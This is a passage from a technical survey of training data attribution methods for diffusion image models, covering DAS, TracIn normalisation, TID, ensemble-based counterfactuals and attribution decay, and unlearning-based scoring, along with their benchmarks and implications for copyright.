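A one-parameter model shows why this could matter. Suppose the prediction is a single number that rises by 1 when the parameter rises by 1. Its errors on two training images are 0.1 and 0.01. Both images constrain the parameter equally, and each contributes 2 to the Gauss-Newton matrix. But their loss gradients are 0.2 and 0.02, so they contribute 0.04 and 0.0004 to ΦᵀΦ, and the image that the model fits better hardly counts. If Φ instead uses gradients of the prediction's squared size, and both predictions are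 about 1, each image contributes about 4, so the two count equally, as they do in the Gauss-Newton matrix.

The experiments further support this explanation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used the plain loss with a Gauss-Newton matrix and got a higher LDS than D-TRAK in every setting they tested. When they kept that matrix and changed only f, to the squared size of the noise prediction, the scores had almost no relation to the actual changes in loss. So D-TRAK's success is probably a sign that the estimate was poor, and it gives little reason to care about the size of a noise prediction.

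### The Diffusion Attribution Score

Lin and colleagues propose comparing the two models' predictions directly. They start from a single denoising step. Given the same noisy image, each model describes the next, slightly cleaner array with a bell curve. The two curves have the same variance σ_t² but different centres, μ and μ′, and the divergence between them is ‖μ − μ′‖²/(2σ_t²). Each centre is a linear function of the predicted noise, so the divergence is proportional to the squared distance between the two predictions. Dropping the constants and averaging over noise levels and noise gives the Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS):

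DAS = E ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε_θ′(x_t, t)‖².

x_t still contains the added noise, but that noise is no longer the correct answer. The table shows each measure for the two-pixel example.

| Measure | Original model | Retrained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Squared size of the prediction | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the prediction's entries | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared distance between the predictions | – | – | 2 |

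Lin and colleagues describe DAS as the divergence between the two models' output distributions. The full divergence would average over everything the original model can generate, but DAS for one image compares the models only on noisy versions of that image.

To avoid retraining, they treat the prediction as linear in the parameters and estimate the change in parameters with one step of Newton's method, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the loss. Apart from its sign, which the squaring removes, the estimated change from deleting x_j is

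(GᵀG)⁻¹ g_j r_j / (1 − h_j), where h_j = g_jᵀ (GᵀG)⁻¹ g_j.

Here g_j is the gradient of the model's output on x_j, G stacks these gradients for all the training images, and r_j is the model's prediction error on x_j. The leverage h_j measures how strongly the fit depends on x_j, and dividing by 1 − h_j removes the deleted example's contribution to the curvature. In the earlier case of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the influence function estimated that deleting 6 would shift the mean by 3/4. The leverage of 6 is 1/4, so dividing the estimate by 1 − 1/4 gives the true shift of 1.

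The network's prediction for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries, but the formula has only one gradient and one error per training image, as if the prediction were a single number. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* describes DAS as using the sum of these entries, though it elsewhere lists the denoising loss as the function that DAS differentiates. Neither the sum nor the loss changes in the two-pixel example, so the practical estimate of DAS can miss changes that its definition captures.

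### How well DAS performs

Lin and colleagues measured the LDS on 1,000 generated images per dataset, using 64 random halves of each training set. The figures below are for 100 noise levels. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and the two ArtBench datasets contain artworks in two and five styles, respectively.

| Dataset | TRAK | D-TRAK | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
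| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| ArtBench-2 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| ArtBench-5 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

DAS has the highest LDS in every comparison. It reached 0.43 on held-out CIFAR-2 photographs, well above its score on generated images. A shortcut that scored only the 1,000 training images most similar in appearance to the generated image, and gave the rest zero, lowered the LDS on generated CIFAR-2 images from 0.30 to 0.23. The less similar training images therefore also carry useful information about the generated image's loss.

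But this benchmark doesn't test what DAS is meant to measure. The true values in it are changes in the denoising loss, the very quantity that Lin and colleagues reject. They defend the choice by expanding the change in loss:

‖ε − ε_θ‖² − ‖ε − ε_θ′‖² = ‖ε_θ − ε_θ′‖² + 2(ε_θ − ε_θ′)·(ε_θ′ − ε).

(They print the last bracket with the opposite sign.) They argue that the last term averages to zero, leaving only the squared distance, because the error of the best possible predictor is uncorrelated with anything computed from the same input. This holds only for an average over the images for which the retrained model is the best possible predictor. Here the average covers only the noise on one image, which a different model generated. In the two-pixel example the last term is −2, which cancels the squared distance completely. If the term really were zero, the original model's loss could never be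 lower than the retrained model's, so deleting data could never make the loss worse, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that in practice it usually does.

The rule does hold with the models' roles reversed. If the original model is the best possible denoiser for the images it generates, the average rise in loss over all those images equals the average squared distance between the two models' predictions. The two measures can still differ for a single image. Their agreement on average may explain why DAS predicts the loss so well. Each model in the benchmark is retrained on half the data, so its loss is usually higher, and the scores only have to predict how much higher.

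A second test is closer to the aim of DAS. For each of 60 generated images, Lin and colleagues removed the 1,000 training images with the highest scores, retrained the model, and generated the image again from the same noise. On CIFAR-2, the median pixel distance between the old and new images was 5.9 with TRAK, 9.0 with D-TRAK and 10.6 with DAS. On ArtBench-2, where they compared compressed codes of the images, the medians were 168, 188 and 204. A similarity measure based on image content gave the same order. So DAS finds training images that matter more to the result, at least in large groups. The 1,000 removed images were a fifth of either training set.

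### What a distance leaves out

A squared distance can't be negative, so DAS doesn't show whether a training image supported the generated image or worked against it. Suppose the true noise is (0.5, 0.5). If deleting a training image changes the model's prediction from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.5), the loss rises by 0.25. If it changes the prediction from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5), the loss falls by 0.25. DAS is 0.25 in both cases. An artist checking whether a picture drew on their work and an engineer looking for data that make a model worse both need to tell these cases apart.

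Distances also don't add up across examples. Suppose deleting one image shifts a prediction by +1 and deleting another shifts it by −1. Each has a squared distance of 1, so the scores sum to 2, but deleting both images may leave the prediction unchanged. Lin and colleagues list the assumption that influences add up among the limitations of DAS. The assumption also fails for signed influence, as the five-number generator showed, but signed scores can cancel.

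Another problem is that randomness in training inflates the distance when it is measured by retraining. Suppose a deletion shifts one entry of the average prediction by 0.1, while the random choices in training give each model's prediction a standard deviation of 1. The expected squared distance between an original and a retrained model is then 2.01, but it is already 2 between two models trained on identical data. Averaging the distance over more pairs of models doesn't remove this excess, but averaging the predictions of many models of each kind before measuring the distance reduces it. Changes in loss aren't inflated in this way, because the random parts cancel on average. The DAS formula avoids the problem by working from a single trained model, though it can't show whether an effect is large compared with the variation between runs.

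### Steps with large gradients

Averaging over noise levels can introduce its own bias. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, adapted TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over the course of training. At each saved point in the run, they used the noise level at which the model had actually trained on each image. They found that the length of a loss gradient depends heavily on the noise level and tends to be greatest at the noisier levels. In a sample of 50 training images, how close an image's noise level was to the one that gave it the longest gradient correlated at 0.7 with the rank of its gradient length.

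A training image with a long gradient can score high even when that gradient points in a very different direction from the generated image's gradient. Suppose the generated image has the gradient (1, 0), and two training images have the gradients (0.9, 0.1) and (2, 10). The dot products are 0.9 and 2, so the second image scores higher. Dividing each gradient by its length changes the scores to 0.99 and 0.20.

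To measure this effect, Xie and colleagues took 500 training images with almost no influence on a test image and recomputed their scores at the noise level that gave each one its longest gradient. The images rose an average of 4,287 places in a ranking of 10,000. Images with long gradients tend to appear at the top of the list for many unrelated queries. With CelebA, only 31% of the entries in the top-ten lists for 16 test images were distinct, and dividing every gradient by its length raised this to 96%.

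Distinct lists can still be wrong, since random lists would be distinct too. A stronger test used a model trained on 5,000 photographs of aeroplanes and 200 handwritten zeros. The unadjusted method often ranked zeros among the top influences on an aeroplane and did worse than random choice, while the adjusted one picked aeroplanes for aeroplanes and zeros for zeros. The bias didn't show when the task was to find the zeros as outliers by measuring each image's influence on itself. Zeros made up 88% of the unadjusted method's top 100 and 86% of the adjusted one's.

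Some of this problem comes from sampling too few noise levels. Over a full training run, the model sees each image at many noise levels, but the method uses only one at each of a few checkpoints. Averaging over more levels would make the scores less arbitrary without discarding the gradient lengths, which contain information because an image with a longer gradient moved the parameters further at that step. Dividing by the lengths favours images that are specific to the query over images that affected the model strongly in general.

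### Distilling the score discrepancy

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy*, from September 2026, builds on DAS and this normalisation. It defines influence as the squared distance between the two models' scores, averaged over noisy versions of the generated image. "Score" here has the log-probability sense explained earlier. For a network that predicts noise, this is the DAS distance with a weight for each noise level. The definition also covers other diffusion models, such as those that predict the clean image.

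The paper's estimator, TID, simplifies this definition. It replaces the network's output with the sum of its entries, applies the same noise to the generated image and every training image, divides each layer's gradient by its length, and drops the weights and the correction for leverage. It uses K-FAC instead of random compression for the curvature.

To test it, the researchers scored the training images for a set of generated images, removed the highest-scoring 2% for each one all at once, and retrained from scratch. They generated the images again from the same noise and compared the changes with those caused by removing the same number of training images at random. In the table, a score of 0.5 means no better than random removal and 1 means perfect separation. TIDE is a faster version of TID.

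| Dataset | D-TRAK | DAS | TID | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| ArtBench-10 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| MS-COCO (captioned photographs) | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The researchers also changed one part of TID at a time on CIFAR-10, which helps to separate the choice of function from everything else.

| Change to TID | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.835 |
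| Squared size in place of the sum | 0.814 |
| Denoising loss in place of the sum | 0.757 |
| Separate noise for each image | 0.758 |
| Gradient lengths kept | 0.783 |
| Gauss-Newton matrix for the curvature | 0.792 |
| Prediction error and leverage restored | 0.838 |

The denoising loss is clearly worse than the sum, as Lin and colleagues would expect, but using separate noise for each image lowers the result just as much. The gap between the sum and the squared size is smaller than 0.027, the standard error of TID's own result. The Gauss-Newton matrix lowers the result here, although Mlodozeniec and colleagues had good reasons to prefer it. They were predicting changes in loss, while in this test any removal that visibly changes the regenerated images raises the score, so the best estimator may depend on what is being predicted. TID's results also don't confirm that the score distance is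 the right definition of influence, because the sum of the entries misses the change in the two-pixel example that the distance would detect.

TID still needs gradients for the whole training set for every image queried. TIDE avoids this by training a small network on the diffusion model's internal activations. TID ranks the images in each batch of training images by their influence on one another, and the small network learns to reproduce those rankings, with most weight on the top places. The network turns each image into a list of as few as 768 numbers, and the similarity between two lists serves as the attribution score. The training images' lists are computed only once, so a query takes milliseconds, which is less time than generating the image. It uses between a ten-thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of TID's computation. Each diffusion model and dataset needs its own small network.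 Because that network learns only the order of the training images, its scores don't estimate how much deleting an image would change the model.

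## The image regenerated from the same noise

The most direct way to find out what a photograph contributed to a generated image is to retrain the model without it, generate an image from the same prompt and sampling noise, and compare the two images. If they match, the photograph apparently made no difference, whereas a change such as a cat becoming a dog shows that it did. This comparison needs no labels or probabilities, but it does require a measure of distance between images. It also assumes that the same noise plays the same role in both models.

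### Why the noise might not match

The generator with five training numbers computes z = μ + σu from a random number u. Refitting it without the number 4 changes the output for the same noise only slightly, from 5.41 to 5.58. Now suppose the refitted model computes μ − σu instead. Its output distribution is exactly the same, because u and −u are equally likely, but the same noise now gives 2.42. The output appears to have moved about 18 times as far, even though the same training number was deleted.

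Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) point out in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* that rotating the noise fed to a GAN or a variational autoencoder doesn't change the overall distribution of its outputs. Two training runs may settle on different rotations, so the same noise can produce unrelated pictures. When one of these generators is retrained without some of its data, the picture may therefore change for reasons unrelated to the deletion.

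Diffusion models lack this freedom. They learn the score, the direction in which the log-probability of a noisy image rises fastest, and the data distribution fixes the score at every noise level. Two models that learn the same distribution therefore learn the same scores, and a deterministic sampler that follows those scores takes the same noise to the same image. For one-dimensional data with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a diffusion model that learns only these two numbers turns a starting value x into

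z = μ + σ(x − μ)/√(σ² + s²),

where s is the standard deviation of the starting noise. When s is large, this is almost exactly μ + σu. The plus sign is no longer optional, because the score always points towards the mean and the sampler never crosses it.

### Separate data, nearly the same image

Real networks only approximate the score, so experiments have to test whether they agree. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues removed near-duplicates from a collection of face photographs and trained pairs of diffusion models on subsets with no photograph in common. With up to 100 photographs each, the models memorised their training images, so the same noise gave two different faces. With 100,000 each, the two models produced nearly identical faces that didn't resemble anything in either training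 set. But one noise sample led to two different people, and the denoising paths separated about halfway through.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, found similar agreement between models with different architectures and training procedures. They generated images from the same 10,000 noise samples with each model and counted how often a copy-detection network classified two models' images as near-copies. Models trained on the same data agreed when the dataset was small enough to memorise and again when it was large enough for them to generalise, but agreed less at sizes in between. The GANs and variational autoencoders they tested mostly failed to agree. A changed image is therefore hardest to interpret for datasets of intermediate size, because unstable training may cause part of the change.

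"The same noise" has to include both the starting array and the fresh random numbers that the standard sampler adds at every step. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (Emmerling, Günther and Kappel, 2026) separated the effects of the two, using face models trained by Kadkhodaie and colleagues. On a scale where 1 means the same image up to brightness, the average similarity between two runs was 0.91 when they shared the added noise and 0.02 when they didn't. When the added noise was shared, the starting array hardly mattered, with a similarity of 0.93 for the same array and 0.89 for different ones. Replacing the noise in the first or last fifth of the 250 steps changed the face less than replacing it in the middle. Running the comparison therefore requires the seed or a full record of the noise, neither of which comes with a picture found online.

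Some starting arrays of noise also produce less stable images than others. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan predicted how much two models would disagree for each array, using only the pixel covariance and the dataset size. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the actual disagreement over 1,000 arrays. An image from an unstable array will change more than average whichever data an experimenter deletes, which is a good reason to compare every deletion with a random one of the same size.

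They also found that much of the agreement comes from simple statistics that random halves of a dataset share, such as the mean image and the covariance of the pixels. When they split the data so that these statistics differed, the models agreed much less. Deleting a random set of photographs barely changes these statistics, but deleting every photograph of snow may change them noticeably. The mapping from noise to images can then shift even for pictures that contain no snow. This shift is a real effect of the deletion, but it doesn't show that the original picture depended on the snow photographs. Similarly, deleting 0 in the five-number generator moved the regenerated item but made the original more probable.

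### An ensemble with removable parts

In *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Dai and Gifford (2023) avoid retraining for every training image by using an ensemble of diffusion models, each trained on a different part of the data. The ensemble averages its members' noise predictions at every denoising step. To find out what it would have produced without a certain training image, they remove every member trained on that image and generate again from the same noise.

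The difficulty is removing one image without losing others. Suppose there are six images and four members, and each image goes to a different pair of members.

| Image | Members trained on it |
|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 |
| B | 1 and 3 |
| C | 1 and 4 |
| D | 2 and 3 |
| E | 2 and 4 |
| F | 3 and 4 |

Removing A means switching off members 1 and 2. Member 3 was trained on B, D and F, and member 4 on C, E and F, so the remaining members still cover all five other images. This works for any number of images as long as each one goes to the same number of members and no two go to the same set of members. No image's set can then contain another's, so when one image's members are switched off, every other image still has at least one active member that was trained on it.

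The number of available sets grows very fast: there are 705,432 ways to choose 11 members out of 22, and more than a billion ways to choose 16 out of 33. The number of models to train therefore grows only with the logarithm of N, the number of images, while ordinary leave-one-out needs N retrained models. Generation still takes time because the ensemble has to produce a new picture for every deletion. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* reports that this took up to a few days for 50,000 deletions.

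Gifford calls the method "absolute" in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), because the remaining members were never trained on the deleted image. Earlier methods only estimated the effect of a deletion. But switching off members doesn't leave quite the same ensemble that retraining would have produced. In the six-image example, the remaining ensemble has half as many members, and it relies more on F, which both members were trained on, than on the other images. The 2023 experiments suggest that such differences affect the results. Dai and Gifford trained seven models on seven kinds of handwritten digit and removed one kind at a time. Removing the digit shown in a generated picture changed it to another digit 93% of the time, as it should. Removing a different digit also changed the picture to another digit 43% of the time, and they couldn't tell how much of this was due to having only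 four models left. An ensemble can therefore exaggerate the influence of the data, which makes a result showing almost no influence more convincing.

Training images can also influence the output through the software that compresses images before they reach the diffusion model. For several datasets, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* used the compressor from Stable Diffusion, whose own training data may have included some of the same images. Switching off ensemble members doesn't remove any influence through the compressor. For one set of faces, the researchers also trained their own compressor on separate photographs.

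### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, used such ensembles to measure how influence changes with dataset size. Their measure is the counterfactual radius, the largest change that removing any one unit of data makes to a generated image. They trained 24 ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images from seven collections, including digits, clothes, faces and paintings, and generated 25 to 100 images with each. The unit removed was a single image in 16 ensembles, all the photographs of one person in six, and all the works of one artist in two.

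The radius shrank as the training set grew, which the paper calls attribution decay. The average radius roughly followed a power law, which is a straight line when radius and number of images are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Training set size accounted for 85% of the variation between ensembles with distance measured in pixels (R² = 0.85), and 59% with distance measured by OpenCLIP, a network that compares the content of images. Some of the remaining variation comes from the mix of collections, since collections such as digits and faces differ in more than size.

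The radius doesn't have to shrink as the dataset grows. It is the largest change that any deletion produces, and a larger dataset has more possible deletions, each of which could produce an unusually large change. This alone should make the radius grow.

Dai and Gifford ruled out several other explanations:

- The ensembles might have caused the decline. They therefore trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models: one on 256 digits, one on 1,024 digits, and one for every way of leaving out a single digit. The radius was again smaller for the larger set.
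- One image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. To hold the share constant, they divided the digits into 96 groups and removed a group at a time, or about 1% of the data. A group had two or three digits in the smallest dataset and about 85 in the largest, which had 8,192, and the radius still fell.
- Most of the ensembles trained on small datasets had seen each image more often. When the researchers equalised the number of passes over a collection of faces, the decline remained.

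The effect also appeared in ensembles that follow text prompts or class labels. The fixed-share test is the most informative of these checks because it shows that the dilution of each image doesn't fully explain the effect. A model with thousands of digits to learn from depends less on any particular 1% of them.

The results for artists are weaker than those for single images. They come from only two ensembles, one trained on 1,336 artworks and the other on 50,000. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* lists datasets of these sizes as different collections, the smaller one of faces from artworks and the larger one of art in general, so the difference between them might reflect the subject as well as the number of works. The reported p-value for artists, below 10⁻²², shows that the two groups of pictures differ reliably, but not why.

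Direct retraining confirms the trend only up to 1,024 digits, and beyond that the evidence comes from ensembles. Commercial image generators train on up to about a billion images, thousands of times more than the largest ensemble was trained on. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* extended the fitted line to 100 million images and predicted changes too small to see. That prediction is plausible, but nobody has tested it at that scale.

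### Pictures that no single deletion changes

With continuous pixel values, the radius is practically never zero. Dai and Gifford therefore trained an ensemble on digits whose pixels were either black or white. Of the 3,731 digits it generated, 14 stayed exactly the same whichever unit they removed.

*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* describes a random split of 59,984 digits into 190 groups, so each deletion removed about 316 digits instead of one. That makes the result stronger than it first appears. But the ensemble had 20 members, each trained on about a tenth of the data, and there are exactly 190 ways to choose two members out of 20. Each deletion therefore seems to have switched off only two members, which would make the output more stable than switching off half of them.

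The same method can test attribution by similarity, in which software credits the training image that looks most like the generated one. Dai and Gifford removed the credited unit, generated again from the same noise, and checked whether the new picture was still closest to the unit they had just removed. If it was, they counted the original attribution as false. Some pictures change their nearest neighbour for unrelated reasons, so they corrected for this:

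false attribution rate = p₁/p₂.

Here p₁ is the share of attributions that stay the same after the credited unit is removed, and p₂ is the share that stay the same after a random other unit is removed. If p₁ is 0.6 and p₂ is 0.8, the rate is 75%. The rate rose with training set size in two series of 62 ensembles, one trained on digits and the other on clothes.

In one of their examples, an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks generated a picture whose nearest match was *Man in Prayer*, a painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the ensemble generated a clearly different picture from the same noise. In another, an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated a landscape closest to Thomas Jones's *View of Castel Gandolfo*, but removing all of Jones's works hardly changed it. A generated image's resemblance to a training work is therefore poor evidence that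 the work was necessary for generating it.

### When several causes are each enough

In MIT's account, Dai concludes more broadly that if removing each piece of data in turn doesn't change the output, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them. This assumes that a piece didn't affect the output if removing it changes nothing, which isn't always true.

Suppose a training set contains two nearly identical photographs of a lighthouse, A and B, and the model can learn to draw the lighthouse from either one alone.

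| Photographs removed | Picture from the same noise |
|---|---|
| None | The lighthouse |
| A | The lighthouse |
| B | The lighthouse |
| A and B | An empty coast |

No single deletion changes the picture, so its counterfactual radius is zero. Yet the model generated this lighthouse because its training data included photographs of it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. When two causes are each sufficient, neither is necessary, so a test that removes one at a time misses both. The false attribution rate has the same flaw. If software credits A, the image regenerated without A is still closest to A, so the test counts the attribution as false.

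A picture can also depend on many small contributions, none of which is sufficient alone. When a motion passes by 70 votes to 30, the voters decide the outcome together, though no single voter could have changed it. One alternative is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages the effect of adding an item to every possible selection of the others. It would divide the credit for the lighthouse equally between A and B.

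Dai and Gifford suspect that attribution decays because of redundancy: the features that matter to a model recur across many training images, so any one source is replaceable. If so, removing duplicates from the training set might make the model's outputs easier to attribute. They also define attribution narrowly, as finding one unit of data that is responsible for an output. Their conclusion follows under that definition, but it doesn't imply that the output is independent of the training data, or even of a small part of it.

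This matters for a proposed safeguard in which a developer would keep generating pictures until one had a small enough radius to guarantee that it was unattributable. A generator that had memorised the lighthouse would pass this test with a perfect copy, as long as A and B counted as separate units. Memorised pictures often appear many times in the training data, so this case is plausible. To prevent it, the developer would first have to find the duplicates and treat them as one unit.

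Dai and Gifford set other limits on their findings:

- Their results describe average behaviour. Other researchers have found that models trained on about a billion images still produce near-copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million.
- The results concern single units. They don't rule out attribution to larger groups, and in the extreme case one can always attribute a picture to the entire training set.
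- All the experiments use diffusion models. Dai and Gifford expect attribution decay in other kinds of model, because redundancy is a feature of the data, but they haven't tested this.

The comparison is harder to set up for language models. They generate one token at a time, so if deleting a training example changes an early token, everything after it can change.

### The copyright argument

To establish copyright infringement, a claimant usually has to show that the defendant had access to the work. Dai and Gifford write that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access", which would let developers avoid copyright protections by collecting enough data. In MIT's account, Gifford adds that the findings raise questions about fair use, whether outputs are new works, and how to pay creators. He also thinks companies should have to show that their outputs don't derive from individual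 people or works.

The word "access" seems wrong here. Access ordinarily means a reasonable opportunity to see or copy the work, and a developer whose training set contains a painting had that opportunity whether or not the painting affected a particular output. An unchanged picture is better evidence that the model would have produced the same thing without the painting, which is a different defence. It is also irrelevant to whether copying the painting into the training set was lawful.

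James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, draws a more cautious conclusion in the same account. Courts could have used reliable attribution to determine whether a resemblance came from copying or coincidence. If attribution fails for the models that matter, they will need other ways to assess copying. On this reading, the study removes a possible source of evidence but does not settle the case for either side.

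The artist Sarp Kerem Yavuz raises a harder example in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (2026). Suppose a developer removes all of David Hockney's work from a dataset, but parodies of *A Bigger Splash* and glimpses of it in other pictures remain. Dai says a model might still produce something like the painting. Yavuz notes that someone could then argue in court that there was no infringement, since the original wasn't in the data. But the parodies exist only because Hockney painted the original, so deleting his files doesn't remove his influence. A fair test would have to delete everything that shows the painting, which is a much larger and vaguer set than one artist's works.

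Yavuz doubts that the massive scale of copying will make anyone accept it. Dai acknowledges the oddity in the same column, saying that for those who regard training on people's data as infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is."

The same decay may protect privacy. If a generated face stays the same no matter whose photographs are left out of training, it reveals little about any one person. But this is only a tendency, so it doesn't rule out rare cases of memorisation, which a guarantee such as differential privacy has to cover.

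### Removing many images at once

If single images are replaceable, influence can be defined for sets of images instead. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) call a set influential if a model retrained from scratch without it can no longer reproduce the generated picture. Under this definition, the two lighthouse photographs are influential together. Finding the best set would require retraining for every possible combination, so they score images one by one and take the K with the highest scores.

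The scores come from reversing the question. Instead of removing each training image and looking at the generated one, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues make the model unlearn the generated image z and look for the training images that suffer. They change the parameters by

θ ← θ + (α/N) F⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where L is the denoising loss, α sets the size of the step, and F is the Fisher information matrix, a stand-in for the Hessian that limits damage to everything else the model has learned. The score of a training image x_j is the resulting rise in its own loss. For a small step, this is approximately

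(α/N) ∇L(x_j)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Apart from α and the choice of matrix, this is the influence function for the loss on z. The matrix is symmetric, so to a first approximation the effect of x_j on z equals the effect of z on x_j. One round of unlearning therefore gives scores for the whole training set, although the researchers still have to compute the loss on every training image. They change only the parts of the network that connect the prompt to the picture. When they raised the loss without F, the scores were no better than random.

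They tested the method on a model trained on about 118,000 captioned photographs. For each of 110 generated images, they removed the top K training images, retrained from scratch, and measured the loss on the original generated image and how much that image differed from the one regenerated from the same noise and prompt. DINO in the table is a general-purpose network for comparing images that uses no information about the generator. Higher numbers mean the removed images mattered more.

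| How they chose the images to remove | Rise in loss (×10⁻³), K = 500 | Rise in loss, K = 4,000 | Squared pixel error (×10⁻²), K = 500 | Pixel error, K = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Similarity by DINO | 4.8 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| TRAK | 5.2 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| Unlearning the generated image | 5.6 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 6.1 |

Removing 4,000 random images had no more effect than removing 500, so the numbers in the first row probably reflect the retraining itself. This baseline accounts for over half of the pixel error in every row, but the choice of images also clearly matters. Removing the 4,000 images picked by the unlearning method, only 3.4% of the data, raised the loss almost three times as much as removing 4,000 at random.

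The best method depends on the measure. Unlearning, which is designed around the loss, does best on the loss, but by only 0.2 at both sizes. D-TRAK leads clearly on pixels, so it is the better choice here for someone who cares about what the same noise would have produced. DINO does surprisingly well with 4,000 images, better than TRAK on both measures. Similar images may be important as a group even if each one is replaceable.

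Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues acknowledge that ranking training images separately ignores interactions within groups. They also show that a user can unlearn just one region of a generated picture. In a scene with a motorcycle and a stop sign, the method attributed the two regions to different training images.

*Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* refines this approach in a method called MUCS. While it raises the loss on the generated image, it keeps training on real data so that the model doesn't forget them. It also stops raising the loss near the level of an untrained network, since a higher loss would no longer represent forgetting. To score a training image, MUCS compares its loss before unlearning, L₁, with its loss afterwards, L₂:

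(L₂ − L₁)/(L₂ + L₁).

A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores only 0.09. MUCS averages this score over 100 noise samples, using the same samples for both models and every training image. When the researchers used different noise for each measurement, performance on captioned photographs fell by 19%. No other change they tried lowered it by more than about 6%.

For each of 20 generated images, they removed the top 2% of training images together and compared the regenerated picture with those from random removal. Pictures from the same seed stay similar enough for random removal to be a useful baseline, even when a random 40% of the data is missing. A score of 0.5 again means no better than random, and each figure is an average over four measures of similarity.

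| Dataset | CLIP similarity | D-TRAK | DAS | Unlearning with the Fisher matrix | MUCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| ArtBench | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Captioned photographs | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.76 |

MUCS has the highest average on all three datasets, though its lead on captioned photographs is small. The method from Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues did well in their own test but is barely better than chance here. The MUCS researchers blame its formulation and the difficulty of choosing its settings, which they tuned only on CIFAR-10. The two tests also used different networks, so an unlearning method that works on one model may need considerable adjustment for another.

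The MUCS researchers also acknowledge that unlearning a generated image does not prove that the affected training images caused it. The causal evidence comes from retraining without those images, and it applies to them as a group. On CIFAR-10, 2% of the training set is 1,000 photographs, and removing all of them can change a generated image even if removing any one would not.

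## Distributions, properties and groups as the target

Some attribution questions are about how the training data changed what a model tends to produce, such as why an image generator draws horses so often or why its pictures have become less varied. Here f can be a property of many outputs, like the share that show a horse, measured for both the original model and the retrained one. This avoids having to match each new picture to an old one, but it requires choosing the property and often also which training data to remove together.

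### The images still possible at each step

In 2023, Georgiev and colleagues took an early step in this direction by asking how training data affect the images that a diffusion model could still produce partway through generation. Generation runs from step 1,000, where the array is pure noise, down to step 0, where the image is finished. Finishing the image many times from the array at step t, x_t, with fresh random numbers each time gives samples from p_θ(·|x_t), the distribution of final images still possible at that point. At step 1,000 this distribution covers everything the model generates, and at step 0 it is a single image.

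For one generated horse, they ran a classifier on such samples at each step. The share classified as horses rose steeply between about steps 650 and 500, so the horse forms in that interval. Features formed within similarly short intervals in Stable Diffusion, a much larger text-to-image model.

Georgiev and colleagues then scored the training images at individual steps. At about step 575, the images with the highest positive scores began to show horses. From about step 500, the images with the most negative scores showed horses too, which seems odd because those images are supposed to steer generation away from the result. They suggest that nearly every image the model could still produce by then contains a horse, so the remaining influence concerns details such as the horse's colour.

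The horse classifier only identifies the relevant steps and plays no part in f. The output function is a denoising loss at step t:

f_t = Σ ‖ε_i − ε_θ(a_t x̂ + b_t ε_i, t)‖²,

where the sum runs over 20 noise arrays ε_i. Here x̂ is the original model's one-step guess at the finished image, which approximates the average of the images still possible. This avoids generating hundreds of images at every step, but an average can misrepresent a distribution. If half the possible horses face left and half face right, the average is a blur that resembles neither. The guess also stays fixed when the model changes. So f_t measures how well a retrained model denoises the original model's guess, which is only indirectly related to the images that the retrained model could produce.

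Scoring each step separately reveals effects that a single total would hide. For a generated red car on a grey background, a training photograph of a red car on grass had the highest score in the early steps and the lowest later, possibly because of the grass. Scores from steps at least 500 apart were almost uncorrelated. Very noisy estimates would also produce this pattern, but noise can't be the whole explanation because the scores had some power to predict the results of retraining at every stage of generation.

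Two features can form at the same time, so Georgiev and colleagues also attributed regions of an image. They drew a mask around an object by hand and counted only the prediction errors inside it. The highest-scoring training images then matched the object under the mask. They judged these matches by eye and didn't retrain the model to confirm them.

### Testing the step-by-step scores

Georgiev and colleagues computed their scores with TRAK and compared them with two simple similarity measures, one that compares pixels and one that compares content using CLIP. They ran three tests, on CIFAR-10 and on captioned photographs.

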